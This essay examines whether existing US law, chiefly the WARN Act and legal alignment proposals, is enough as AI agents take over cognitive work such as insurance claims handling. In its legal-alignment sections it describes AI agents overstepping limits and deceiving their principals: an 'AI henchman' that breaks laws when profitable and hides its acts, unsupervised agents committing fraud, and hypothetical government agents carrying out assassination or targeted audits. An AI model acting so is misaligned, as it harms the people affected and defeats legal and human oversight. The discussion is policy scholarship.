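# Is existing law enough when AI takes over cognitive work?

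## The question, and what current law says when a firm automates mental work

Cognitive automation is the use of AI to do mental work, including judgment and decisions, that organisations used to pay or appoint people to do, such as writing software, settling insurance claims, drafting contracts and advising on decisions. People who study it disagree about how much new law it calls for. Some think it is enough for AI systems and the firms that use them to obey existing law. Others think the largest losses could occur even if everyone obeys it.

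They are mostly concerned with displacement, the loss of a human role to AI. Dismissal is its most visible form, but a firm can also displace people by not hiring those it otherwise would have, or by moving a decision to a machine while the person who used to make it keeps the job. These less visible forms matter a lot here because US employment law mostly applies when an employer dismisses someone.

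Much of the new automation runs on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions themselves, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that does programming tasks usually done by skilled engineers. In January 2026 the US insurer Travelers said that more than half of its claims were eligible for straight-through processing, which means settlement without human handling, and that two-thirds of eligible customers chose it, according to Coverager's *Travelers reports fourth quarter and full year results*. That is roughly a third of all claims. By June OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying model, described the Travelers claim assistant as a fully autonomous voice system and reported that 90% of customers completed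 their claims through it. This figure comes from a vendor, and it doesn't measure how well the claims turned out.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether it is enough for AI to obey the law depends on which of three problems a person is worried about.

One problem is that the AI system itself may break the law. Kolt gives the example of a start-up founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring a small team, and no human oversees the agents after the first instructions. One agent scrapes websites for market research, which may breach their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas to use in a prototype, and the prototype may infringe someone's intellectual property. A third writes revenue forecasts for investors that may amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. These acts could be civil or criminal wrongs if a person did them. Researchers who try to prevent them through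 the design of AI systems call their field legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and presents it as a "lower bound" that other safeguards must supplement.

An injured party cannot currently sue an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold legal rights and duties. The injured party has to hold the founder or the firm liable instead, which Kolt thinks may be hard. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for what another did on its behalf, but it is awkward to apply when a program acted on its own and the founder never told it to lie.

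The remaining problem is what protection people have when they lose their roles and nobody has broken the law. Even if the start-up's agents had respected every licence and every forecast had been honest, the founder would still have hired no one. A clear rule about who pays for the agents' mistakes would not change that either. Kolt and colleagues separate legal alignment from the regulation of firms that build and use AI, and they want both, but a firm can satisfy both without hiring anyone.

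### An insurer and its 300 claims handlers

Take an insurer with 800 full-time staff at one US site, none of them under a union contract. Three hundred handle claims, and the insurer moves their work to AI agents.

The case is invented, but the insurance industry is doing similar things. In May 2026 the brokerage Acrisure announced that it would cut 2,250 jobs, about 11% of its workforce, in phases through 2027, and its chief executive cited AI. It had already cut 400 accounting and back-office roles in October 2025. *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026) reports that claims processing is among the first functions insurers automate, ahead of underwriting. Alan Schnitzer of Travelers said the company's claim call centre population was "down by a third" and that four centres would become two during the year (Carrier Management, 2026). These are employers' accounts of why jobs went. An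 analyst Green interviewed noted that savings raise margins and, at listed insurers, the share price, which gives executives some reason to talk up AI.

Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may end a job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. The invented insurer may therefore dismiss workers because software costs less. It does not have to prove that the agents do the work better, and the at-will rule does not require it to retrain anyone or pay severance.

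Discrimination law limits how the insurer chooses whom to dismiss. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids dismissing people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. If the insurer kept 100 handlers and nearly all the 200 it dismissed were over 50, it would need to explain how it chose them. If it dismissed the whole department, handlers would have much less basis for challenging its choices. Older handlers might still argue that the cut fell unfairly on older workers because the claims staff were older than the rest of the site. The insurer would reply that it chose the department because of the cost of the work, which would probably be a strong defence.

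Claims-handling rules protect policyholders. State insurance law generally requires an insurer to acknowledge a claim promptly, investigate it reasonably and explain a refusal. The company has this duty whether a person or a program opens the file, so responsibility is easier to assign here than in Kolt's start-up. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that state officials are also piloting a tool in 12 states to evaluate how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. If an examiner found that the agents refuse valid claims, which might happen, the insurer would have to fix the agents or pay. None of this restores a handler's job, except where a rule reserves a particular decision for a human. If the agents prove faster and more accurate than the handlers were, claims-handling rules are, if anything, a reason to automate.

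### Sixty days' notice

That leaves the federal layoff-notice law, the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act. Congress passed it in 1988, fifteen years after members first introduced such a bill. It requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' written notice of a "mass layoff". A layoff qualifies if, within any 30-day period, at least 500 employees at a single site lose their jobs, or at least 50 do and they make up at least 33% of the site's workforce. These numbers don't include part-time staff or anyone who joined within roughly the past six months.

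Three hundred of 800 is 37.5%. If the insurer dismisses the handlers together, it must notify each of them, the state's unit for dislocated workers and the chief elected official of the local government. The Act allows shorter notice, or none, for a failing company seeking capital, for business circumstances that nobody could reasonably foresee, and for natural disasters. A firm that planned its own AI rollout will find it hard to qualify for any of these exceptions.

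Notice may also be due if the layoffs count as a "plant closing", which includes the shutdown of one operating unit if 50 or more people lose their jobs, with no percentage test. The Labor Department's rules, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define an operating unit broadly enough to include a distinct work function, so a claims department could qualify even at a site of several thousand. But the rules treat a shutdown as the effective cessation of production or of the work a unit performs, and here software continues the claims work. A court could plausibly decide either way on whether the unit has shut down. The decision matters because an employer can easily stay below the 33% threshold. If the insurer keeps 37 handlers and dismisses 263, the share is 32.9%.

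Even when the Act applies, it requires little of employers. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a notice must describe the planned action, state whether it is permanent, give the expected dates and name a contact. The insurer need not mention AI. Cause is also irrelevant when counting layoffs toward the Act's threshold. In *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (1989), the Department of Labor rejected a commenter's proposal to add layoffs together only when they stemmed from the same business decision, because the definitions "say nothing about cause". That reading helps workers, because an employer cannot escape the threshold by giving each dismissal its own reason. It also means that the notices are not a dependable record of which jobs were lost to AI.

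An employer that skips the notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days. It also faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, at most $30,000 for the full period, but avoids the penalty if it pays the workers within three weeks. The Department of Labor cannot enforce these rules. Workers, their representatives or local governments have to sue, and Congress denied federal courts the authority to stop a layoff. An insurer could therefore dismiss all 300 handlers tomorrow if it accepted owing each of them up to two months' pay and benefits.

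Compliance also looks uneven, though the evidence the Congressional Research Service cites is old. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, compared notices with federal layoff data. It found 1,257 closings and layoffs that seemed to require notice but had none on file with the state. It could also match only 717 of 5,349 notices to an actual closing or layoff, though some of the unmatched notices may have come from employers giving notice to be safe, which the department encourages.

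### The same loss over eighteen months

Now suppose the insurer dismisses nobody but stops hiring. As people across the site resign or retire, claims handlers move into the jobs it still needs done, and after 18 months it has 500 staff and no claims handlers.

That is 16 or 17 departures a month, or about 50 in any 90 days. The 90-day figure matters because Congress foresaw that employers might split one layoff into several smaller ones. Under the WARN Act, smaller groups of employment losses within 90 days count together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. But the Act's definition of "employment loss" excludes voluntary departure and retirement, and a handler who takes another job at the same site has not lost employment. The count is therefore zero, so nobody receives a notice and the insurer has broken no rule. Even if the insurer had dismissed people at this pace,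 it would have stayed far below a third of the site, and only the plant-closing rule could have applied.

The timetable requires a site of 800 to lose 200 people a year. That is 25% annual turnover, which is high, but an insurer with steadier staff can take longer or pay people to leave. The Department of Labor accepted in 1989 that departures under incentive schemes, including early retirement, are voluntary if the employer applies no undue pressure. It gave the example of an employer closing a unit of 55 people, six of whom take early retirement. That leaves 49 dismissals, so "technically" there may be no covered closing. The department still advised such an employer to give notice, because wrongly predicting the retirements would cost 60 days' pay for at least 50 workers, while giving notice would cost only the price of 55 letters. An employer that already has six signed retirement agreements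 does not face that risk.

Chubb, another large insurer, is taking something close to the slow route. In December 2025 it told investors that it expected to cut about 20% of its workforce of roughly 43,000, or some 8,600 jobs, over three to four years as it automated, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The Royal Gazette quoted its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, as saying that natural turnover "substantially supports our ability to reduce headcount". The plan needs net departures of 5% to 7% of the original workforce a year, a much slower pace than in the invented case. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the travel-insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, is cutting 1,500 to 1,800 posts across Europe through severance agreements, early retirement and similar offers. It spent six months negotiating with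 works councils, which represent employees inside European firms. Under the US Act, departures that staff freely accepted on such terms would not count as employment losses.

WARN also counts job losses separately at each site, so a cut as large as Acrisure's could produce many notices or very few, depending on how it is spread across offices and months.

The law covers even less when workers keep their jobs but AI takes over their decisions. If the insurer keeps a few handlers to approve whatever the AI agents propose, those handlers may have very little left to decide. But unless the insurer also cuts their hours by more than half for six months, they have no employment loss that requires notice.

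So the insurer can comply fully and still displace the whole department. A defender of current law could fairly reply that this is not a defect, because Congress wrote WARN to give people time to adjust, firms have always been free to change how they work, and someone who leaves for a better job has lost nothing. Greenberg himself expects a more competitive Chubb to grow and, over time, to employ more people. The defense is right about the people who leave, but it is weaker for those who would have been hired to replace them. They never had the job, so they have no dismissal to contest, and the employer can't identify them to send a notice. California legislators responded to this gap in 2026 with a bill that would require employers to tell state agencies when they permanently stop hiring for work that AI has taken over, according to the National Law Review's description of its April text.

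### What people propose

Responses to cases like this one differ. Some researchers want developers to design AI agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, an approach known as law-following AI. Others would apply existing law to the firms that use AI and wait for evidence of harm before writing more. Some propose giving AI agents a legal status of their own, perhaps as legal actors that have duties but not the general rights of a person. Others would reserve certain decisions for humans, however good the software becomes. Those most concerned about the handlers want employers to give notice and bargain before the work moves, and would apply the same requirements to hiring freezes. Advocates of new taxes largely accept that the work will move and want the public to share in the gains. Some doubt that law can be enough, because people whom the economy and the state no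 longer need may also lose the means to get laws passed and enforced.

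## Designing AI systems to obey existing law

Suppose a manager at the invented insurer wants to refuse valid claims above $20,000 unless the policyholder complains twice. Giving that order to 300 claims handlers is risky because some would object, a few might resign, and one might report it to the state insurance department. AI agents that do what the company asks could apply the policy to every open file the same afternoon. So a firm that replaces its staff with agents also loses people who might have refused an illegal order. Supporters of legal alignment want developers to design agents that would refuse it too.

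### How the idea developed

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked in legal and policy roles at OpenAI, proposed law-following AI in a series of online posts in 2022. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) quotes his definition of it as an AI system that rigorously complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules", interprets them by legal methods, and treats them as if they applied to it the way they apply to a person. The set need not include every law, although critics often assume that it does.

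Nay himself was more interested in law as a source of information. Training can cover only a small sample of the situations an AI system will meet, so developers cannot specify the right action for each one. People who draft contracts also cannot foresee everything that might happen between the parties, so they rely on broad standards that people can apply to new situations. Nay wanted AI systems to learn from statutes, court opinions and contracts how people express vague goals and what a society values. He accepted that law partly reflects who held political power. But he thought the alternatives, such as surveys, people labelling "ethical" situations, or the beliefs of AI developers, had no authoritative way of combining what different people want.

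In 2025, *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, turned the posts into a policy proposal. Current language models can read statutes as written, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would need to translate each legal rule into code before a machine could follow it. Agents can also look up amendments or consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want developers to design agents that obey the law in general, and legislators to impose duties on the agents themselves.

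Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks that earlier writers treated law too much as an umpire and neglected its use as a coach. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027, the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, while an equally well-rated hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Criminal law rules out some ways of getting a better price, such as blackmailing the hotelier, but it does not help ChatGPT choose between the two hotels. Other areas of law do. Agency law requires people who act on behalf of others to serve them, so ChatGPT should not pick a worse room because it earns OpenAI a higher commission. Contract law provides ways to infer what a person meant from past dealings and common commercial practice.

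Kolt and colleagues combine these ideas and divide legal alignment into three pathways. The first uses legal rules to specify what an AI system should do, so a coding agent building a website would check the licences before copying anything. The second borrows methods of legal interpretation. Suppose a user tells an agent to unmask anonymous social media accounts, and its system prompt (the model's standing instructions) contains only the words "respect privacy". The agent would compare similar past cases and consider the purpose of the instruction. The third bases the system's design on legal relationships, so an assistant handling someone's money would stay within the authority it was given, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear.

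This last pathway may fit existing products. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that trustees and company directors owe to the people they serve.

### Why obeying the user is not enough

A major goal of AI safety research is intent alignment, meaning that an agent reliably does what its principal intended. Developers cannot yet guarantee this. Even if they could, the result might be what O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group calls an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would be worse for the principal.

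A henchman would break any law when the expected gain to its principal exceeded the risk, but it would not do so carelessly. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the whole shipment in a traffic stop. It could also be a better accomplice than a person. It has no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, its operator may be able to erase its memory, and it could hide what it did from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing anything. It also lacks the respect for the law that, along with fear of punishment, leads human employees to obey it.

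The market may not lead developers to build law-following agents. Any legal constraint on an agent could make it less useful to its user, so a developer that sells law-following agents could lose customers to one whose agents will break the law for their users. Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone, but many might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways.

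Liability is an alternative to telling developers how to design AI agents. A company that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to make sure they obey the law. The workshop participants disagreed about how well this would work. Some expected rules adapted from employer and corporate liability to give private firms adequate incentives. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies insure themselves against claims, so liability changes their behaviour only if insurers can price the risk accurately or push their customers to reduce it. Cyber insurance, which looks like the closest comparison, does not seem to have improved security practices much.

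Liability also works poorly when a user gives a harmless instruction and the agent commits a crime to carry it out, since it may be unjust to hold the user fully responsible. Designing AI systems to obey the law therefore seems to add most where lawsuits are weak or come too late. It probably adds less when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, because the policyholder knows whom to sue, though many people with small claims will never do so.

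### Why law and not ethics

If obedience to the user is not enough, developers need another constraint. They can use the law, or they can train models on ethical principles that users cannot override, which researchers call value alignment. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues lists four advantages of law over such principles.

Legitimacy is the most important of these. In a democracy, voters choose the people who make the law and can replace them, whereas a handful of employees at an AI company may choose the ethical principles its systems follow. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites the backlash when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers as an example of what can go wrong when companies make these choices.

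Developers can also find the law in authoritative sources (constitutions, statutes and court decisions), while no list of moral principles is similarly recognized. Legal rules tend to be more precise than moral ones. A duty to acknowledge a claim within a set number of days leaves much less open than "treat policyholders fairly." Courts can also settle disagreements about what a legal rule means, whereas moral disagreements can go on indefinitely.

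Existing law looks like a safer place to start than good values, because people have already written it down, argued over it and tested it in court. No one yet knows how to give an AI system good values and verify that they have succeeded. If someone did, it might be persuasive to object that such a system would obey the good laws anyway, so making it obey the bad ones too could only make it worse.

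A harder problem is that some laws are terrible. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also recognise that a system which chooses which laws to follow would undermine the equal application of law. One possible response they mention is to align systems with international human rights. But someone still has to decide that human rights override a domestic statute, and in practice that may be the developer. So the legitimacy argument doesn't remove the developer's own moral judgment, but it does mean that fewer cases depend on it. That is still a large benefit if most laws in a functioning democracy are tolerable.

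### Agents that exercise government power

The argument for designing AI systems to obey the law is strongest for agents that governments use, because the ordinary remedies for lawbreaking are weakest against governments. Immunity rules often stop people from suing officials. When a suit succeeds, the government may pay the damages, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes. The legal system therefore relies heavily on preventing lawless action, through oaths, injunctions and procedures that require several officials to agree. Human officials also fear prison and disgrace, and most have a conscience, but an AI agent that merely obeys instructions has none of these reasons to refuse an unlawful one.

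O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2032, in which a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed, even if the president were immune. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also describe less dramatic cases, such as AI agents at the tax authority selecting political opponents for audits. The agents could leave no record of a deliberate choice, which would make the practice very hard to challenge in court.

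O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose using Congress's control of spending as a remedy. To get money for AI agents, an agency would have to show, before deploying them, that they obey the law, using a specified method of evaluation. This would apply to surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, but perhaps not to an agent that writes leaflets for national parks. Such a condition might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but they want a stronger case before relying on it.

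Supporters are much less sure about private firms, even though insurers, banks and software companies are the kinds of employers now moving mental work to AI. They think it is obviously better for private agents to follow the law, but they don't claim that the state should ban those that don't, because police and civil suits already provide a significant safeguard. Few workshop participants disputed that liability deters AI government agents less than human ones, but they disagreed a lot about whether the same is true of private agents.

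### What a developer would have to decide

A developer that wants its claims agent to obey the law has to make several choices first. Kolt and colleagues list five of them.

The developer needs to know which jurisdiction's law applies. The policyholder may live in Ohio, the insurer may be based in Connecticut, and the servers may be in Virginia. The policyholder's state is the natural choice for claims rules, but another state's law could govern stored medical records. An agent could work out which law applies from location data, the contract and a regularly updated database of local rules, though it would often need to do this separately for each action.

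In choosing which areas of law to include, O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. This is a sensible starting point if the aim is to prevent serious harm. But an agent could follow all of these laws and still ignore the specialised regulations that protect policyholders from slow or unexplained decisions.

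The method of interpretation matters even when the rule is clear. If state law requires the insurer to acknowledge each claim promptly, an automatic email sent one second after the claim arrives satisfies the wording. A textualist, who goes by the plain meaning of a statute, might find that sufficient. A purposivist, who asks what the legislature was trying to achieve, might want some sign that the insurer had begun to look at the claim. Judges disagree about such questions, but each judge decides a limited number of cases, while a developer that picks one method for a widely used agent applies it to millions of decisions at once.

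The level of assurance a developer can give depends on the rule. For a few simple rules, a developer may be able to formally prove that the system cannot take a certain action. For most rules, a developer can offer only a probability of compliance. If the insurer's agents handle 200,000 claims a year and comply with a rule on 99.9% of them, they will still break it 200 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule and on how often the human handlers broke it.

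Finally, someone has to enforce the choices. Developers can add legal material to training data, write legal requirements into the system prompt, filter out unlawful requests and actions, or withhold tools until the agent has the approval a person would need. When a law changes, they can update the system prompt quickly and relatively cheaply, whereas changes to training can cost a great deal more. For oversight from outside the company, Kolt and colleagues suggest independent testing before and after release, certification in high-risk fields, and incident reporting. O'Keefe and colleagues would add penalties for possessing or using henchmen in many settings, and technical barriers that keep henchmen off large computing systems.

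Enforcement can create its own legal problems. The workshop report gives the example of an agent, designed to prevent crime, that learns from its training that men commit more violent crime than women. If it then refuses some requests from men that it would accept from women, it could break discrimination law.

This approach assumes that models are good enough at legal reasoning, and the evidence for that is fairly encouraging. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. But an effective henchman would also need legal skill, to work out which violations were worth the risk. Exam grades therefore can't show whether a developer has built a law-following agent or a henchman. Telling them apart requires separate tests of whether agents obey the law in practice.

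### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents require

AI companies already write some expectations about obeying the law into the documents that guide how they train their models. These include OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. According to Kolt and colleagues, the Model Spec requires compliance with applicable laws and ranks rules in a "chain of command", but it can still be hard to decide which value should prevail in a particular case. The Model Spec's guidance on a principle such as fairness consists of only a few short scenarios.

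The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 no longer incorporates those texts. Kolt and colleagues still count it among the documents that contain legal principles, and they note that it is meant to give guidance on conflicts between values, which the earlier version lacked.

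It is uncertain how much these documents matter. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take them as a sign that the industry is moving towards law-following AI. Kolt and colleagues are more cautious, saying that current systems are not generally designed to comply with the law and that detailed information about the law's role in their design is not public. The two views are compatible, since it is much easier to write that a model must comply with applicable law than to settle the five choices above and test the result. The companies also wrote these documents and can rewrite them. Kolt and colleagues therefore want outside researchers to have access to the specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed where necessary.

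### Legal terms that assume a human mind

Gaps in the law remain even if an AI system is perfectly designed to obey it, which is why Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound. Some of these gaps exist because lawmakers were writing for people.

Many offences require a guilty mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Suppose the agent in Kolt's start-up inflates the company's revenue forecasts for investors. Fraud generally requires that the person making a statement knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. The founder may have believed the forecasts, and it is controversial whether an agent can know anything in the legal sense.

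O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem for now by asking whether a human who took the same actions would probably have broken the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a similar test, referring to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The test works well for extortion, where the behaviour leaves little doubt about its purpose. It is less helpful for the forecast, because an honest optimist and a fraudster could write the same one. O'Keefe and his co-authors think several approaches to mental states could work but have not chosen one, and they rank the choice among the field's most important research questions.

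Negligence law has a related difficulty because it defines the standard of care by what a "reasonable person" would do. One option is to test whether models already judge reasonableness as people do. The workshop report describes a study in which jurors, deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution, gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Language models had the same bias. This suggests that models can imitate human judgments of care fairly well, but if AI systems can be much safer than people, a human standard may be too low for them.

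Another proposal would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, doing the same task. Suppose human handlers make harmful errors in 30 of every 10,000 claims and typical AI agents in 10. If each group handles half the claims, the average is 20, and a weaker AI product that makes 15 errors passes. Once AI handles 90% of the claims, the average falls to 12 and the same product fails. The standard would tighten as automation spread, without any new legislation. Human handlers would also look worse against the standard each year, which might give firms another reason to replace them.

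### Lawful acts in large numbers

Other laws work only because people are slow, busy and easily discouraged. Kolt and colleagues warn that an action that is harmless when a person takes it may be damaging when AI systems take it much faster or on a much larger scale.

Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts as they pursue their users' goals, and consumer complaints to regulators seem a natural extension. Imagine a state insurance department with 20 examiners who each resolve five complaints a day. Together they can resolve 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. Policyholders send 1,500 a month, because complaining takes an evening and most people give up.

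Now suppose a million policyholders have AI agents that draft and file complaints in seconds, and 2% of those agents file one each month. The department receives 20,000 complaints a month and resolves 2,000, so the backlog grows by 18,000 a month. After a year it is 216,000, which would take the examiners nine years to clear even if no more arrived. A family whose house has burned down now waits behind thousands of people disputing small deductions. Yet no agent has broken any rule, and every complaint may be justified. The law allows users to file justified complaints, so a law-following agent would have no reason to hold back.

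The department could respond by automating its own work, charging a fee or limiting how many complaints an agent may file. Any of these might be sensible, but they would change institutions and rules, which a developer can't do by aligning its agent to existing rules.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that making agents follow rules written for people might slow them down enough for humans to monitor them and step in. This seems right where the law already requires a waiting period or a signature, but such rules would slow agents much less where people were slowed only by the effort involved. Kolt and colleagues also hope that legal alignment could prevent AI systems from fixing prices, but similarly only if the law targets the conduct that causes concern.

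### Perfect enforcement

The opposite problem is that agents might obey the law too strictly. Legislators usually expect people to break some rules and officials to overlook many of the violations. Drivers speed to reach a hospital, for example, and most people think they should. A car that never exceeds the limit would disrupt a practice that the public and lawmakers quietly accept. The workshop report raises a similar worry about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Software that monitored compliance across the whole internet would suddenly put rarely enforced rules into effect, possibly more aggressively than legislators intended.

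Breaking the law can also help improve it. Kolt and colleagues mention civil disobedience, and they worry about AI systems that never resist a law or challenge an established interpretation of it.

Supporters can reasonably reply that they never asked for perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, and they would be stricter about some laws than others. This avoids the absurd results of perfect obedience, but someone must decide how much illegality to permit and write it down. A police officer can ignore a driver doing 58 in a 55 mph zone without making a general commitment, but a developer that lets its cars do the same has adopted a policy that it would have to defend in court after the first fatal accident.

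A more general reply to these worries is that corporations raised similar ones, and courts and legislatures still found ways to bring them under the law. A company has no mind, can act in many places at once and may be far more powerful than any individual. Kolt and colleagues cite the law's record with multinational corporations and government bureaucracies as a reason for optimism about much more capable AI. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise treat the invention of corporate personhood as a precedent for imposing duties on a new kind of entity.

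Corporate law is an encouraging precedent, but a weaker one than it first appears. As O'Keefe and his co-authors point out, the law regulates corporations by regulating the people who act for them. A prosecutor can charge the manager who gave an illegal order, and the employee who received it can refuse or call a journalist. Cognitive automation removes many of these people. If AI agents reliably refuse illegal orders, they might fill the gap, and the history of corporate law would then be a fair guide. Otherwise, firms will be harder to control than they were in the past.

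### Lawful displacement

Almost none of this helps the 300 claims handlers. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that AI agents could cause severe inequality and economic dislocation, and they say these risks deserve serious attention. But they set these risks aside because their proposal concerns threats to life, liberty and the rule of law.

Suppose the insurer uses a law-following agent to plan the move to automated claims. If a manager tells it to dismiss all 300 handlers tomorrow, the agent should refuse and explain that the WARN Act requires 60 days' notice. If the manager then asks for a cheaper option, the agent could suggest dismissing 263, just under the Act's 33% threshold. A system that interprets statutes by their purpose might object to a number chosen only to avoid giving notice. Kolt and colleagues want agents to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter, although they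 note that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients all the time.

The hiring freeze is different because Congress chose not to count voluntary departures. The insurer is therefore not exploiting a drafting error when it does not replace people who leave. An agent that respected both the letter and the purpose of the Act could plan the whole 18 months, including which handlers to move and when, and would have no reason to refuse any of it.

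Legal alignment might even speed up the adoption of AI, though it looks like an added expense. Kolt and colleagues argue that systems which reliably follow the law would be especially valuable in fields such as health care and finance, and would reduce their users' exposure to lawsuits. Policyholders would benefit by facing fewer unlawful refusals of their claims. But an insurer that had kept its claims handlers because it did not trust software with legal duties would lose one of its better reasons for keeping them.

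A supporter could fairly say that protecting workers is a legislature's job, and that an agent shouldn't be expected to invent duties its user does not have. Law-following agents might also make new protections more effective. If Congress extended layoff notice to hiring freezes, agents across thousands of firms could apply the new rule soon after it took effect, even where managers had never heard of it. Compliance would then be considerably better than it has been with the WARN Act, but this depends on Congress passing such a rule.

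## Applying existing law to firms and waiting for evidence

Some people would advise Congress to leave the WARN Act alone for now. They argue that the law already governs the people and companies that use AI, whatever tools they choose, and that courts can apply it case by case. In their view, Congress should pass new statutes only after there is evidence of harm that existing ones don't cover. This approach relies on liability and doesn't require anyone to build a law-abiding AI agent.

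### Technology-neutral law

A law is technology-neutral if it regulates what people do, or the harm they cause, without naming the tools they use. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether someone commits it by letter, telephone or software. The state claims-handling rules that bind the invented insurer are also technology-neutral.

When a new tool leads to a dispute, a court asks whether the facts satisfy an existing rule. If the wording is unclear, the court often considers the rule's purpose. Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, call this the black letter model and compare it to dressing an alien who has just landed. Humans can check whether a ready-made suit fits, perhaps with some alteration, before they pay a tailor to design a new one. Existing law may be irrelevant to the new problem, but a new law written for AI may be redundant.

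Existing law occasionally doesn't fit a new technology. Some statutes required signed documents, which left the status of online contracts in doubt, so in 2000 Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act. Courts could no longer reject a contract merely because it was electronic. The act was narrow and left the rest of contract law largely unchanged.

### Air Canada's chatbot

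The best-known example of a court extending old law to AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book flights after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot said customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but a page linked in the same answer said they could not. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

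The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A seller commits that wrong if it owes a customer a duty of care, carelessly says something untrue or misleading, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". A customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

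Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, is more critical, calling it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. His criticism has some merit, because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on or explained how its chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had tested the chatbot carefully and so was not negligent.

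Still, the tribunal reached a sensible result without new law. If the insurer's claims agent wrongly told a policyholder that her burst pipe was covered, and she paid a plumber because of it, she could make a similar argument. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to an agent that works for weeks without instructions, which is one reason some scholars want to reform liability for AI agents.

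### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday requires a court to stretch old law much further. Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. It processed almost one million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Mobley alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. Workday denies this and says that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

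Discrimination statutes mainly cover employers, which was a problem for Mobley because Workday was not going to employ him. The court let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, partly to avoid loopholes in liability, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth. Without a theory like this, a vendor could screen applicants for thousands of employers and never have to defend its product in court.

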